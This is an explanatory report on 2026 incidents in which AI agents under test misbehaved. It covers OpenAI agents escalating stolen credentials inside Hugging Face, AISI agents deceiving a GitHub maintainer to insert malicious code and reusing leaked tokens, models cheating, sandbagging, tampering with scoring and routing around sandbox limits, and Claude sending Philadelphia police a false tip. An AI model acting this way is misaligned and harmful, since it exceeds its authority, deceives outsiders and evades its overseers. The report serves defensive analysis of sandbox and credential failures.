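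A program that uses a database or a cloud account needs a credential when it runs. If developers write the credential into the code, everyone who can read the code gets it, and it stays in the project's history after they delete it. They therefore usually put it in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The same code can then run in testing and in production with different credentials. Hugging Face recommends that its users store credentials this way, according to ITPro's 2024 article *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

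The drawback is that the whole program can read the setting, including parts that don't need it. On Linux, a running program's environment also appears as a file, so a flaw that lets an outsider read files on the machine can reveal every credential in that environment.

Hugging Face had such a flaw in the workers that read users' uploaded datasets and return the first rows. A dataset can include a configuration that lists where its data is. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset whose configuration listed files on the worker's own disk. Three minutes later, the worker had returned its environment, including credentials, as if it were rows of data. The stolen credentials were on the message board less than half an hour after that.

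*Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, a company that sells credential-management software, points out that Hugging Face's list of approved web addresses had blocked the agents' earlier attempts to make the worker fetch things over the network, but did not apply to local files. Refusing local files would have closed this hole. Giving the worker no valuable secrets would have been safer still, because its job was to open files from strangers. Later that day, agents used a second flaw in the same loader to run their own code on the workers.

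### How one secret led to the next

The worker's environment contained cloud keys and a database password that never expired. But the agents got much further by using each identity to obtain a stronger one.

From inside a worker, the agents requested credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a virtual machine temporary credentials for its own use. The containers on the machine didn't need this service, but nothing blocked their access to it. With the credentials, the agents could act as the machine, which the cluster allowed to issue tokens for a storage program. That program's account could create containers anywhere in the cluster, and no policy blocked privileged ones. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the creation of a privileged pod, which gave the agents control of the host, at 19:53 UTC on 11 July.

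The agents then read the cluster's stored secrets. A single record held 136 keys, so anyone allowed to read one could read them all. One key let the agents add devices to Hugging Face's private network, which they did 181 times. Another belonged to a service that connected staff to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had given that same key full administrator rights on many clusters, and the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

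SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they advanced mostly by using exposed service credentials. Delinea overstates this a little when it argues that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control and that ten of the 12 steps in the chain simply read a credential. Its own labels mark only four steps as reads, and the chain began with two software flaws.

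Narrow access rights limited the damage. Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, and the agents never reached the main production database, which accepted connections only from approved addresses. However, they got write access to some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped to users, but as Dubach warns, this does not prove that the agents could not have made one.

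### Detection, scale and the replacement of credentials

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security signals and look for connections among them.

Hugging Face's fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and was less flattering. In a passage that Delinea quotes, the company says its system connected the signals but did not rate the alert serious enough to page the on-call team. The passage doesn't support noze's claim that the system failed to connect the signals. The busiest day was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

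According to the excerpt in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. They got many of the details from the agents' logs, which they retrieved from the CyberGym application. noze reports 7,677 actions for 11 July, or 44% of the total. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before staff cut them off.

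The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so it was hard to tell which credentials they had taken. A first automated search of the logs found only about a quarter of the credentials that investigators recovered after working out how the traffic was disguised. If Hugging Face had replaced only the ones from the first search, most of the stolen credentials would still have worked.

Hugging Face first revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected. It eventually replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. It also advised users to replace their own tokens. Replacing so many credentials took a lot of work, but it was hard to avoid because so many were permanent and shared.

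The replacement also helped to identify the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that they had already been revoked, and OpenAI learned from this that its own models were behind the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### The lifecycle of a secret

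A secret is easiest to control when an operator creates it. Each program should get its own, with a named owner and a stated purpose, so that staff can later revoke it without guessing what will break. Unlike an environment variable, a central secret store can record who reads each secret and block programs from reading secrets that belong to other programs.

A secret's scope covers whether it allows reading or writing, which files it applies to, and which network addresses it works from. In May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets on Spaces, its service for hosting users' applications. It revoked tokens and made fine-grained ones, which users can limit to particular tasks, the new default. BeyondMachines reported that Hugging Face also removed tokens that covered a whole organisation. A new default doesn't narrow the scope of existing tokens, and OpenAI doesn't say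 how old the 14 tokens of July 2026 were.

Expiry limits how long a forgotten copy of a token stays dangerous. Scanning finds the copies, usually by searching code, logs and public files for text that matches a known token format. The company that issued a token can do this best, since it can check whether the token still works and revoke it at once. Operators can also plant decoy credentials that no real program uses, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends decoys against AI agents in particular, because agents can't easily tell a decoy from a real credential.

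Replacing the secret is the last step, and teams tend to put it off because it can break things. For a routine change, an operator installs the new secret everywhere, checks that it works and then revokes the old one. After a theft, the operator should revoke the old secret first, even if a service stops for a while. This is much easier for a team that has practised and knows which programs use the secret.

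### A permanent token and a one-hour token

Suppose a tester's program has to download one private dataset at 09:00. The tester could give it a permanent token with write access to all her files, or a token that can only read this dataset and expires at 10:00. At 11:00 she publishes the program's log, which contains the token, and doesn't notice for 90 days. If she chose the permanent token, anyone who found it in the log could have changed her files during that time, whereas the other token would have expired before the log was published.

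| | Permanent token with write access | One-hour, read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Time it works after publication | 90 days, or 2,160 hours | None |
| What a finder can do | Read, change or delete all her files | Nothing |
| If someone steals it at 09:10 instead | The same, until she revokes it | Download one dataset for 50 minutes |
| Work after discovery | Revoke it and check every file for changes | Check who downloaded the dataset before 10:00 |

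The short-lived token is clearly better against an old leak, such as a login in a paste archive, but it helps less against a theft in progress. OpenAI's agents needed 45 minutes to make use of the Organization 1 login, and less than half an hour to share what they took from Hugging Face's worker, so an hour may be enough time for such agents to misuse a token. Against agents this fast, limiting the token to read-only access matters at least as much as making it expire.

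A program that runs for 34 hours, as some of Anthropic's tests did, would need to renew a one-hour token more than 30 times. If an intruder controls whatever authorises the renewals, expiry offers little protection. The agents inside Hugging Face's cluster issued themselves tokens that lasted only 24 hours, but could create more.

Hugging Face named long-lived credentials among the weaknesses behind the breach. In its conclusions, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it recommends using short-lived credentials, blocking metadata access, and strictly isolating tests.

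### Responsibility for using a stranger's credentials

Whoever leaks a token is responsible for the leak, but the leak doesn't give anyone permission to use the token. Neither the owners of the 14 tokens nor Hugging Face had agreed to take part in a test. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* says that OpenAI had authorised only a test in a sandbox. OpenAI chose the task and the models, switched off the safeguards and ran the network, so it bears the main responsibility for what its agents did with the credentials.

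Others also had duties. Dubach would divide responsibility by who owns each control, which makes Hugging Face responsible for its loader and its shared administrator credential. By the same reasoning, whoever put the CyberGym application online is responsible for leaving it open. Better controls by either would have reduced the harm, but neither could have known that OpenAI was running this test.

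The legal position is less clear. Schneier on Security asks why US prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet after a graduate student, Robert Morris, released it in 1988. A jury convicted Morris, and an appeals court held that the Act required prosecutors to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face, though the company could still have been careless. The comparison is therefore weak on intent, the point that decided the Morris case.

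Testers can monitor their own traffic for other people's credentials. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a stranger's Hugging Face token to look for a file. On 26 May, agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository, then put a small web traffic relay on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July breach. But the requests went through OpenAI's WebCache service, which could have blocked uploads and other people's tokens. An alert on the first such request would have let OpenAI warn Hugging Face about leaked tokens eight weeks before the break-in.

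## Setup problems at the UK AI Security Institute in 2026

AISI's most serious incident of 2026 happened because it had deliberately given agents internet access and had not reconsidered that choice as the agents became better at hacking. Most of the faults at OpenAI, Irregular and Hugging Face, by contrast, were oversights. Three other episodes at AISI that year involved more ordinary faults. Inexperience is a poor explanation for any of AISI's four incidents, because the institute writes sandbox software that other testers use.

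### What a sandbox revealed about its owner

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April, describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent. The institute put the agent in one of its sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, the agent could reach the outside network only through internal proxies that connected it to language models.

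From inside the sandbox, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The remedies in the table's last column are common practice and do not come from AISI.

| What the agent learned | What gave it away | Ordinary remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's name | Domain names in network settings and certificates | Neutral names for anything a sandbox can see |
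| An employee's full name | A username in the container's DNS settings, which it uses to look up network addresses | Project numbers instead of usernames |
| The cloud provider and the hardware | Hardware identifiers and version numbers | None that hides them completely |
| How AISI routes and authenticates requests to models | The agent's own configuration files | Handling those requests outside the sandbox |
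| Over a thousand names of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a purpose) | An internal interface that returned the whole list | Returning only the models that the test uses |

The list of models is the clearest fault, a case of excess privilege. A test needs information only about the models it uses, but this interface also revealed a large part of the institute's research history, because the model names reflected research themes. The other exposures are harder to call mistakes. A server proves its identity with a file called a certificate, which has to contain a name. Engineers often label systems with usernames so that colleagues know whom to ask, which is sensible as long as only colleagues can read the labels.

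AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding the same information in other ways. When AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed the proxy and again found AISI's name in certificates. A network rule that allowed connections only to the proxy would probably have prevented the bypass.

Leaks like these can help an attacker. Many of AISI's tests require agents to use websites that the institute doesn't control, and an agent could include what it has learned in a request to one of them. It might do so because a malicious page contained hidden instructions, or because its own reasoning led it to. An attacker who obtained an employee's name this way could use it to deceive the staff.

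Leaks can also make test results less valid. The agent worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, and a model that knows this may behave differently than in normal use. It might even deliberately underperform to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI doubts that removing every identifying detail would solve this problem, because an unnaturally empty environment also suggests a test. Neutral names therefore protect the institute's secrets better than they protect the validity of its results.

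AISI had told the agent to look for this information, so the experiment measures what a sandbox exposes, not how often an agent would look for it unprompted. Searching for leaks was also good practice, and AISI reported no harm from those it found.

### An unsolvable task and an outside service

On 21 July the institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models that reach a goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. Every model the institute tested for this tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% (about 37 runs) for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (about 67 runs) for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, since the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

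In the most striking case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. AISI did not name the model or explain which setting was wrong.

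The model already had internet access, and it used a computer on the internet to try to get back in. People who build sandboxes worry mostly about a model getting out. A server that refuses connections from the sandboxes but trusts other sources would have no protection against an attempt from outside.

In OpenAI's o1-preview test and Anthropic's January incident, a model that could not finish its task as intended had also started looking elsewhere. If the testers had run a known solution through the finished test, they would probably have found the fault before a model encountered it. AISI says it has since secured its systems further. Its account mentions no change to the models' internet access, although the model had used a third party's service for the attempt. Four days after AISI published this account, agents with open internet access and, in some runs, faulty instructions began to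 act against outsiders.

### Ten runs on the open internet

The evaluation that began on 25 July compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, using virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. According to OpenAI, each agent had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI had turned off the developers' classifiers and turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's.

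Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. The number of affected runs for each model can be calculated from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These percentages are rough at best. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents built on what an earlier agent had left behind.

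In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

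The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the actions from succeeding.

Open internet access also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and included instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. OpenAI's agents had needed a shared package server to exchange notes, but an agent with open internet access can use any website that lets it post, even if each run has separate storage.

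GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the public internet, through an outside service that relays traffic. The server held attack code meant for software in the range. The arrangement did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. A connection opened from inside a sandbox can also carry traffic back in, so testers who allow outbound connections may also be letting outsiders reach the sandbox.

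Nobody at AISI was watching the runs live. The activity went on for up to three days without an alert until the morning of 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The institute might have taken longer to notice an agent that used only ordinary connections.

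The team that ran the evaluation began reading the agent's records within minutes of the alert, and within about an hour AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Nine days earlier, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours after their first alert to begin stopping runs. AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

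### A risk decision that was out of date

According to AISI, the causes included the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and some misconfigured prompts. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, or told them not to deceive people. AISI had accepted open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

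The failure at AISI came from a setting that staff had intended, so comparing the actual settings with the intended ones would have found nothing wrong. The same comparison would have exposed the problem at Irregular, where internet access was a mistake. AISI had looked for misconfigurations shortly before the failure. In early July, it described a two-week search of a staging copy of its research platform, which uncovered several problems, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. A search like that finds settings that nobody intended, but it doesn't reveal when an intended setting has become dangerous.

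A decision to accept a risk can become outdated even when the setting stays the same. When models could barely use a hacking tool, giving them internet access let them download more tools and put outsiders in little danger. By July 2026, a model could research strangers, invent people and argue with a maintainer over several days. The institute had also assumed that models with alignment training didn't need explicit instructions against such behaviour, and that assumption no longer held either.

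The misconfigured prompts made things worse but can't be the main explanation. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report, agents in the harder range sometimes received the other range's instructions, and the standing instructions told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. A comment is a weak source, but mixing up the instructions would be an easy mistake to make when adapting one exercise into another. However, AISI found that agents sometimes behaved the same way with the correct instructions. Without internet access, none of the 19 actions could have happened, regardless of the prompts.

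The institute can be faulted for more than being slow, because much of the evidence that its decision on internet access was out of date came from its own research. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its simulated company attacks. In May, it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. Its July study of cheating described a model using an outside service to attack the institute. In its public account, the institute doesn't say when anyone last reviewed the decision or who was responsible for reviewing it.

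In AISI's defence, testers commonly gave models open internet access, and a test without it may underestimate a model's abilities. AISI wanted models to be able to download tools and imitate real attackers. Downloading tools doesn't require open access, because a default-deny policy can allow the limited number of sites needed. Imitating a real attacker requires much broader access, because real attackers use the whole internet. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the cyber ranges, where it asked models to carry out attacks, were the exception.

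A short list of approved sites might not have been enough either. Programmers publish many of their tools on GitHub, so the list would probably have included it, and the most serious activity took place there. The control would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but block uploads, messages and account creation.

Outsiders also bore most of the risk. The institute got a more realistic test, while the people the agents tried to deceive had no say in the decision and didn't know about it. A tester that considers only the danger to its own systems will accept too much risk to outsiders. AISI's virtual machines worked as intended in July, and no agent tried to break out of them.

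A risk decision is easier to keep current if it records its assumptions, such as which models it covers and which safeguards are off, and expires when any of those assumptions changes. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. The institute had reason to reassess the risk within two months, when it reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack on GitHub.

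### A head start in the hardest test

By the time AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest cyber range, it had cut off internet access for the whole test. This time the setup fault was inside the range. It put no outsiders at risk but changed what the test measured.

The range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had contained a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that this one had no planted way in. Each model started on a machine with security tools but no login to the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

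Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on 10–13 November and succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. The institute published the results on 1 December.

AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything behind them. But a misconfigured router in the range didn't check which side connections really came from, so it accepted some that falsely appeared to come from inside. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models could therefore reach protected internal services "without first compromising the external hosts".

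AISI concluded that the models had in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if they already had a foothold in the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI plans to revise the range to measure breaking in from outside separately from what a model can do once it has a foothold. AISI still considers the result strong support for OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

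Most of this conclusion still holds despite the fault. The models had no login credentials and no planted route, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. Companies also have to plan for intruders who already have a foothold, so the test still answered an important question. The comparison between models is also valid if the router had the same fault in every run, because GPT-5.6 Sol would then have failed despite having the same head start. AISI notes, however, that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

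The phrase "from start to finish" is harder to defend, because the fault let the models skip the first stage. They might well have completed that stage without the fault, but the 23 successful runs don't show whether they could.

AISI also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test recorded. That is reasonable for an attack from inside the network, because more computing time, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the results. The results aren't a floor for an attack from outside, because the head start may have raised them.

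Zorz, citing the technical report, lists other features of the range that made the task easier than it would be at a well-defended company. Nobody was defending the network, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards, so they were at least two months out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked them. The goal was to recover a stored login secret, and AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects such secrets.

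AISI turned it off because it worked badly with nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). Virtual machines are a sensible choice for a dangerous test, but using them to simulate the company left its defences weaker than AISI would presumably have liked. Even when a team makes the right choice for containment, it may have to correct for that choice when interpreting the score.

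### How a setup fault spoils a measurement

NIST, the US standards institute, points out in its work on cheating in evaluations that a test score is useful only if the model earned it by doing what the testers meant to measure. If the model reached the answer by an unintended route, the test may not have measured the intended skill, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

NIST found that models looked up published solutions to capture-the-flag challenges on the internet, and crashed servers with generic attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. In the first case, the open connection is both a containment fault and a measurement fault, because a model can use it to attack third parties or to copy the answer.

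Setup faults can push a score in either direction. Suppose that a share *u* of the tasks in a test is broken, that a model solves a share *p* of the sound tasks, and that it gets credit for a share *c* of the broken ones by some unintended route. Its score is then

score = (1 − *u*) × *p* + *u* × *c*

In a hypothetical test, a fifth of the tasks are broken, and two models can each solve half of the sound ones. One model never takes an unintended route and scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The other passes every broken task by an unintended route and scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%. If a score above 50% triggered stricter safeguards, they would apply only to the second model, even though both are equally able. Excluding the broken tasks would give both models 50%, but the testers would have to know which tasks are broken.

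Some faults are easy to correct afterwards. In September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Correcting Zero Energy's result would require new runs, because no calculation can show how often the models would have got in from outside. Repeating all 24 runs would cost about $7,200 at AISI's reported median costs of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Time may have been a greater obstacle than cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after AISI's test of that model ended.

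Testers can't rely on a model to tell them when something is wrong with a test. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people review the records of every capability evaluation it publishes, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Testers may not have time for this review before a release. Cheating had already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

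## Faults that laboratories found in their own test systems, August to November 2026

After finding that Claude had broken into real companies from Irregular's machines, Anthropic searched its own test systems for faults. By October it had disclosed misconfigured sandboxes, flawed training exercises and models that had misused ordinary web access.

### Misconfigured sandboxes that models had used

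In August, Anthropic ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models to look for misconfigurations and sandbox escapes. It found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It was still fixing them when it published the results on 31 August. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach outside systems.

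The misconfigurations may have been trivial, or another barrier may have stopped the models. As part of a security effort that began in April, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. A model that found a misconfiguration inside a sandbox may therefore have been unable to connect to anything outside the cluster. Irregular's machines had no such second barrier.

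The search could only find faults that left a trace in the transcripts. If a sandbox had an open connection that no model tried, the transcripts would look normal, so the true number of misconfigurations was probably higher than the number found. The finding about escapes covers only tests that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox software.

### Faults in training environments

Like a test, a training environment has a task, a sandbox and a program that scores the result. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. A fault in a training environment can therefore change the model itself, rather than spoil a single result as it might in a test. This is partly how OpenAI's research model picked up its habit of probing its surroundings.

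By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed them all, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and staff could not filter out or fix flaws as fast as new ones appeared. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying software. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

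The 10% includes broken tasks and tasks that a model could score highly on by cheating, as well as misconfigurations, so it is not a rate of misconfiguration alone. It is still high for a company that was already reviewing every environment automatically.

Anthropic had also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning because a model could learn to hide its real reasoning. The company traced the accident to several misconfigurations. Such accidents can happen, for example, when the software passes the scoring program everything the model wrote instead of only its answer.

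Correcting the settings did not undo what the models had already learned. Any harm is also hard to detect, because the written reasoning is one of the main things investigators read to find out why a model acted as it did.

Laboratories can sometimes undo the effects of a fault in training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some of its training environments did mention one, and the model had carried the habit over to the others. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, it had not detected a tendency to cheat until late in training.

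Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own flawed environments to see how much such flaws matter. In some, a model had cheated during a real training run, and in the others, a quality review had found that cheating was possible. Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulated incidents, some based on those at OpenAI and AISI. Another language model generated the result of every action, so nothing real was at risk.

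The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of third parties. It would also tamper with its own scoring, and would give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change. It is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Anthropic picked these environments for their flaws, while a normal training run also contains many sound ones. Anthropic says only that flawed environments may have contributed to those incidents.

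Some evidence also counts against a simple link. In September, Anthropic searched its training runs for the source of the biased reasoning that had led models to treat the real internet as a simulation. It found examples of this reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on. Flawed environments may therefore explain a model's willingness to do harm for a high score better than they explain its mistaken beliefs about where it is.

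### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used live internet access in ways that Anthropic had not intended. Claude had this access partly through a fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

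Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups. The controls in the table are common practice and do not come from Anthropic.

| What Claude did | Control that could have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | A list of the systems that the task requires, with all others blocked |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | A web tool that can only read, or a person's approval before anything goes out |
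| Got data that a website had put behind a token or a fee | An instruction to stop and report when a site asks for a login or payment |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in the fetch tool | A check on the address where a link ends up as well as the one the model supplies |

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune, the model filled in a form in July on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website where the public can send in information about such cases. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I may have information regarding this case." Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter treated the tip as spam before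 it reached detectives.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Claude had sent it by the end of July, at least 68 days earlier. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The delay matters because the police could hardly have found out that a model wrote the tip. A false tip from a model looks much like one from a person, this one was among the spam, and only Anthropic had the record of who wrote it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent those two months following it up. An alert each time a model under test submitted a form to an outside website would have let Anthropic warn the police the same day.

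Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal impact, and considers them much less severe than the break-ins from Irregular's machines. That seems right for the shortened links and for the Philadelphia tip, although the tip had little impact only because a spam filter caught it. It is harder to rank the first group in the table so low, because a model that runs commands on a server through a software flaw is doing much the same thing as the models in the earlier incidents, even if it goes no further.

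Outsiders can't check the ranking for most of the cases. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are sound reasons, but the secrecy leaves the company as the main judge of how much harm its models did. More is known about the tip because the Philadelphia police issued a statement.

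Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a step that *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. This is a blunt measure, because a model's skill at finding information on the web is hard to test on a copy of a few websites, but it means that testers don't have to predict every form a model might fill in.

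The suspension covers evaluations, but some of the cases came from Anthropic's staff using Claude for their own work, much of which requires the web. In August the company had extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents. That monitoring works on stored records, so it can shorten a delay like the one in Philadelphia but can't prevent the tip.

### Separating the setup from the model

A conscientious employee with the same access as the model might well open a folder that the company had meant to lock. The employee would have done nothing wrong, and the fault would lie with whoever set the permissions. But no conscientious employee with a working browser would send the police an invented lead about a murder. The main fault in the Philadelphia case was therefore the model's behaviour, and the setup's only failure was that nothing stopped the model from submitting the form.

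By this standard, the misconfigured sandboxes of August were mostly setup faults, although a model that recognised a mistake and exploited it would share the blame. In the October cases, more of the fault lies with Claude. It was evidently supposed to have web access, as the agents at AISI were, but it met restrictions that marked where it should stop. The website had set the restriction in the case of the token or fee. Anthropic had set the one in the case of the fetch tool, but the tool did not enforce it well enough.

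Both kinds of fault can occur together. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model lost its connection because a sandbox proxy failed, and then tried other ways to reach the internet.

Training environments don't fit neatly into the division between setup faults and model behavior. A scoring program that rewards cheating is a setup fault when an engineer writes it, but after enough training, cheating becomes part of how the model behaves. A laboratory that classifies every incident as one or the other may miss this connection, and if it blames the model, it may leave the faulty environment in place for the next model.

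### What a search of old transcripts can miss

Anthropic found most of these problems by searching stored transcripts. Such a search can cover far more runs than people could read, but its results depend on what the searchers look for. In early September, Anthropic reported that its wider search had found no other incident as severe as the four break-ins. A month later, it disclosed the October cases.

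The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic ranks the October cases lower. But the September result could easily have led readers to think that little else had happened. A visit to a police website should have shown up as internet access, but Claude, which reviewed the flagged transcripts, may have taken a polite message on a web form for normal browsing. The search may also have left out the transcript of the Philadelphia run.

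The numbers also make such a review difficult. Suppose that Claude raised a false alarm on only one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It would send people about 920 false alarms. If it also caught all seven runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real:

7 ÷ (920 + 7) ≈ 0.8%

People who see 130 false alarms for every real one tend to stop looking closely. Something similar happened with the training environments, where Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in training for too long. False alarms can't fully explain this, because faults were much more common among the environments than break-ins were among the transcripts. The reviewers also had more flags than they could keep up with, and dismissing a flag takes less work than repairing an environment.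 Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate.

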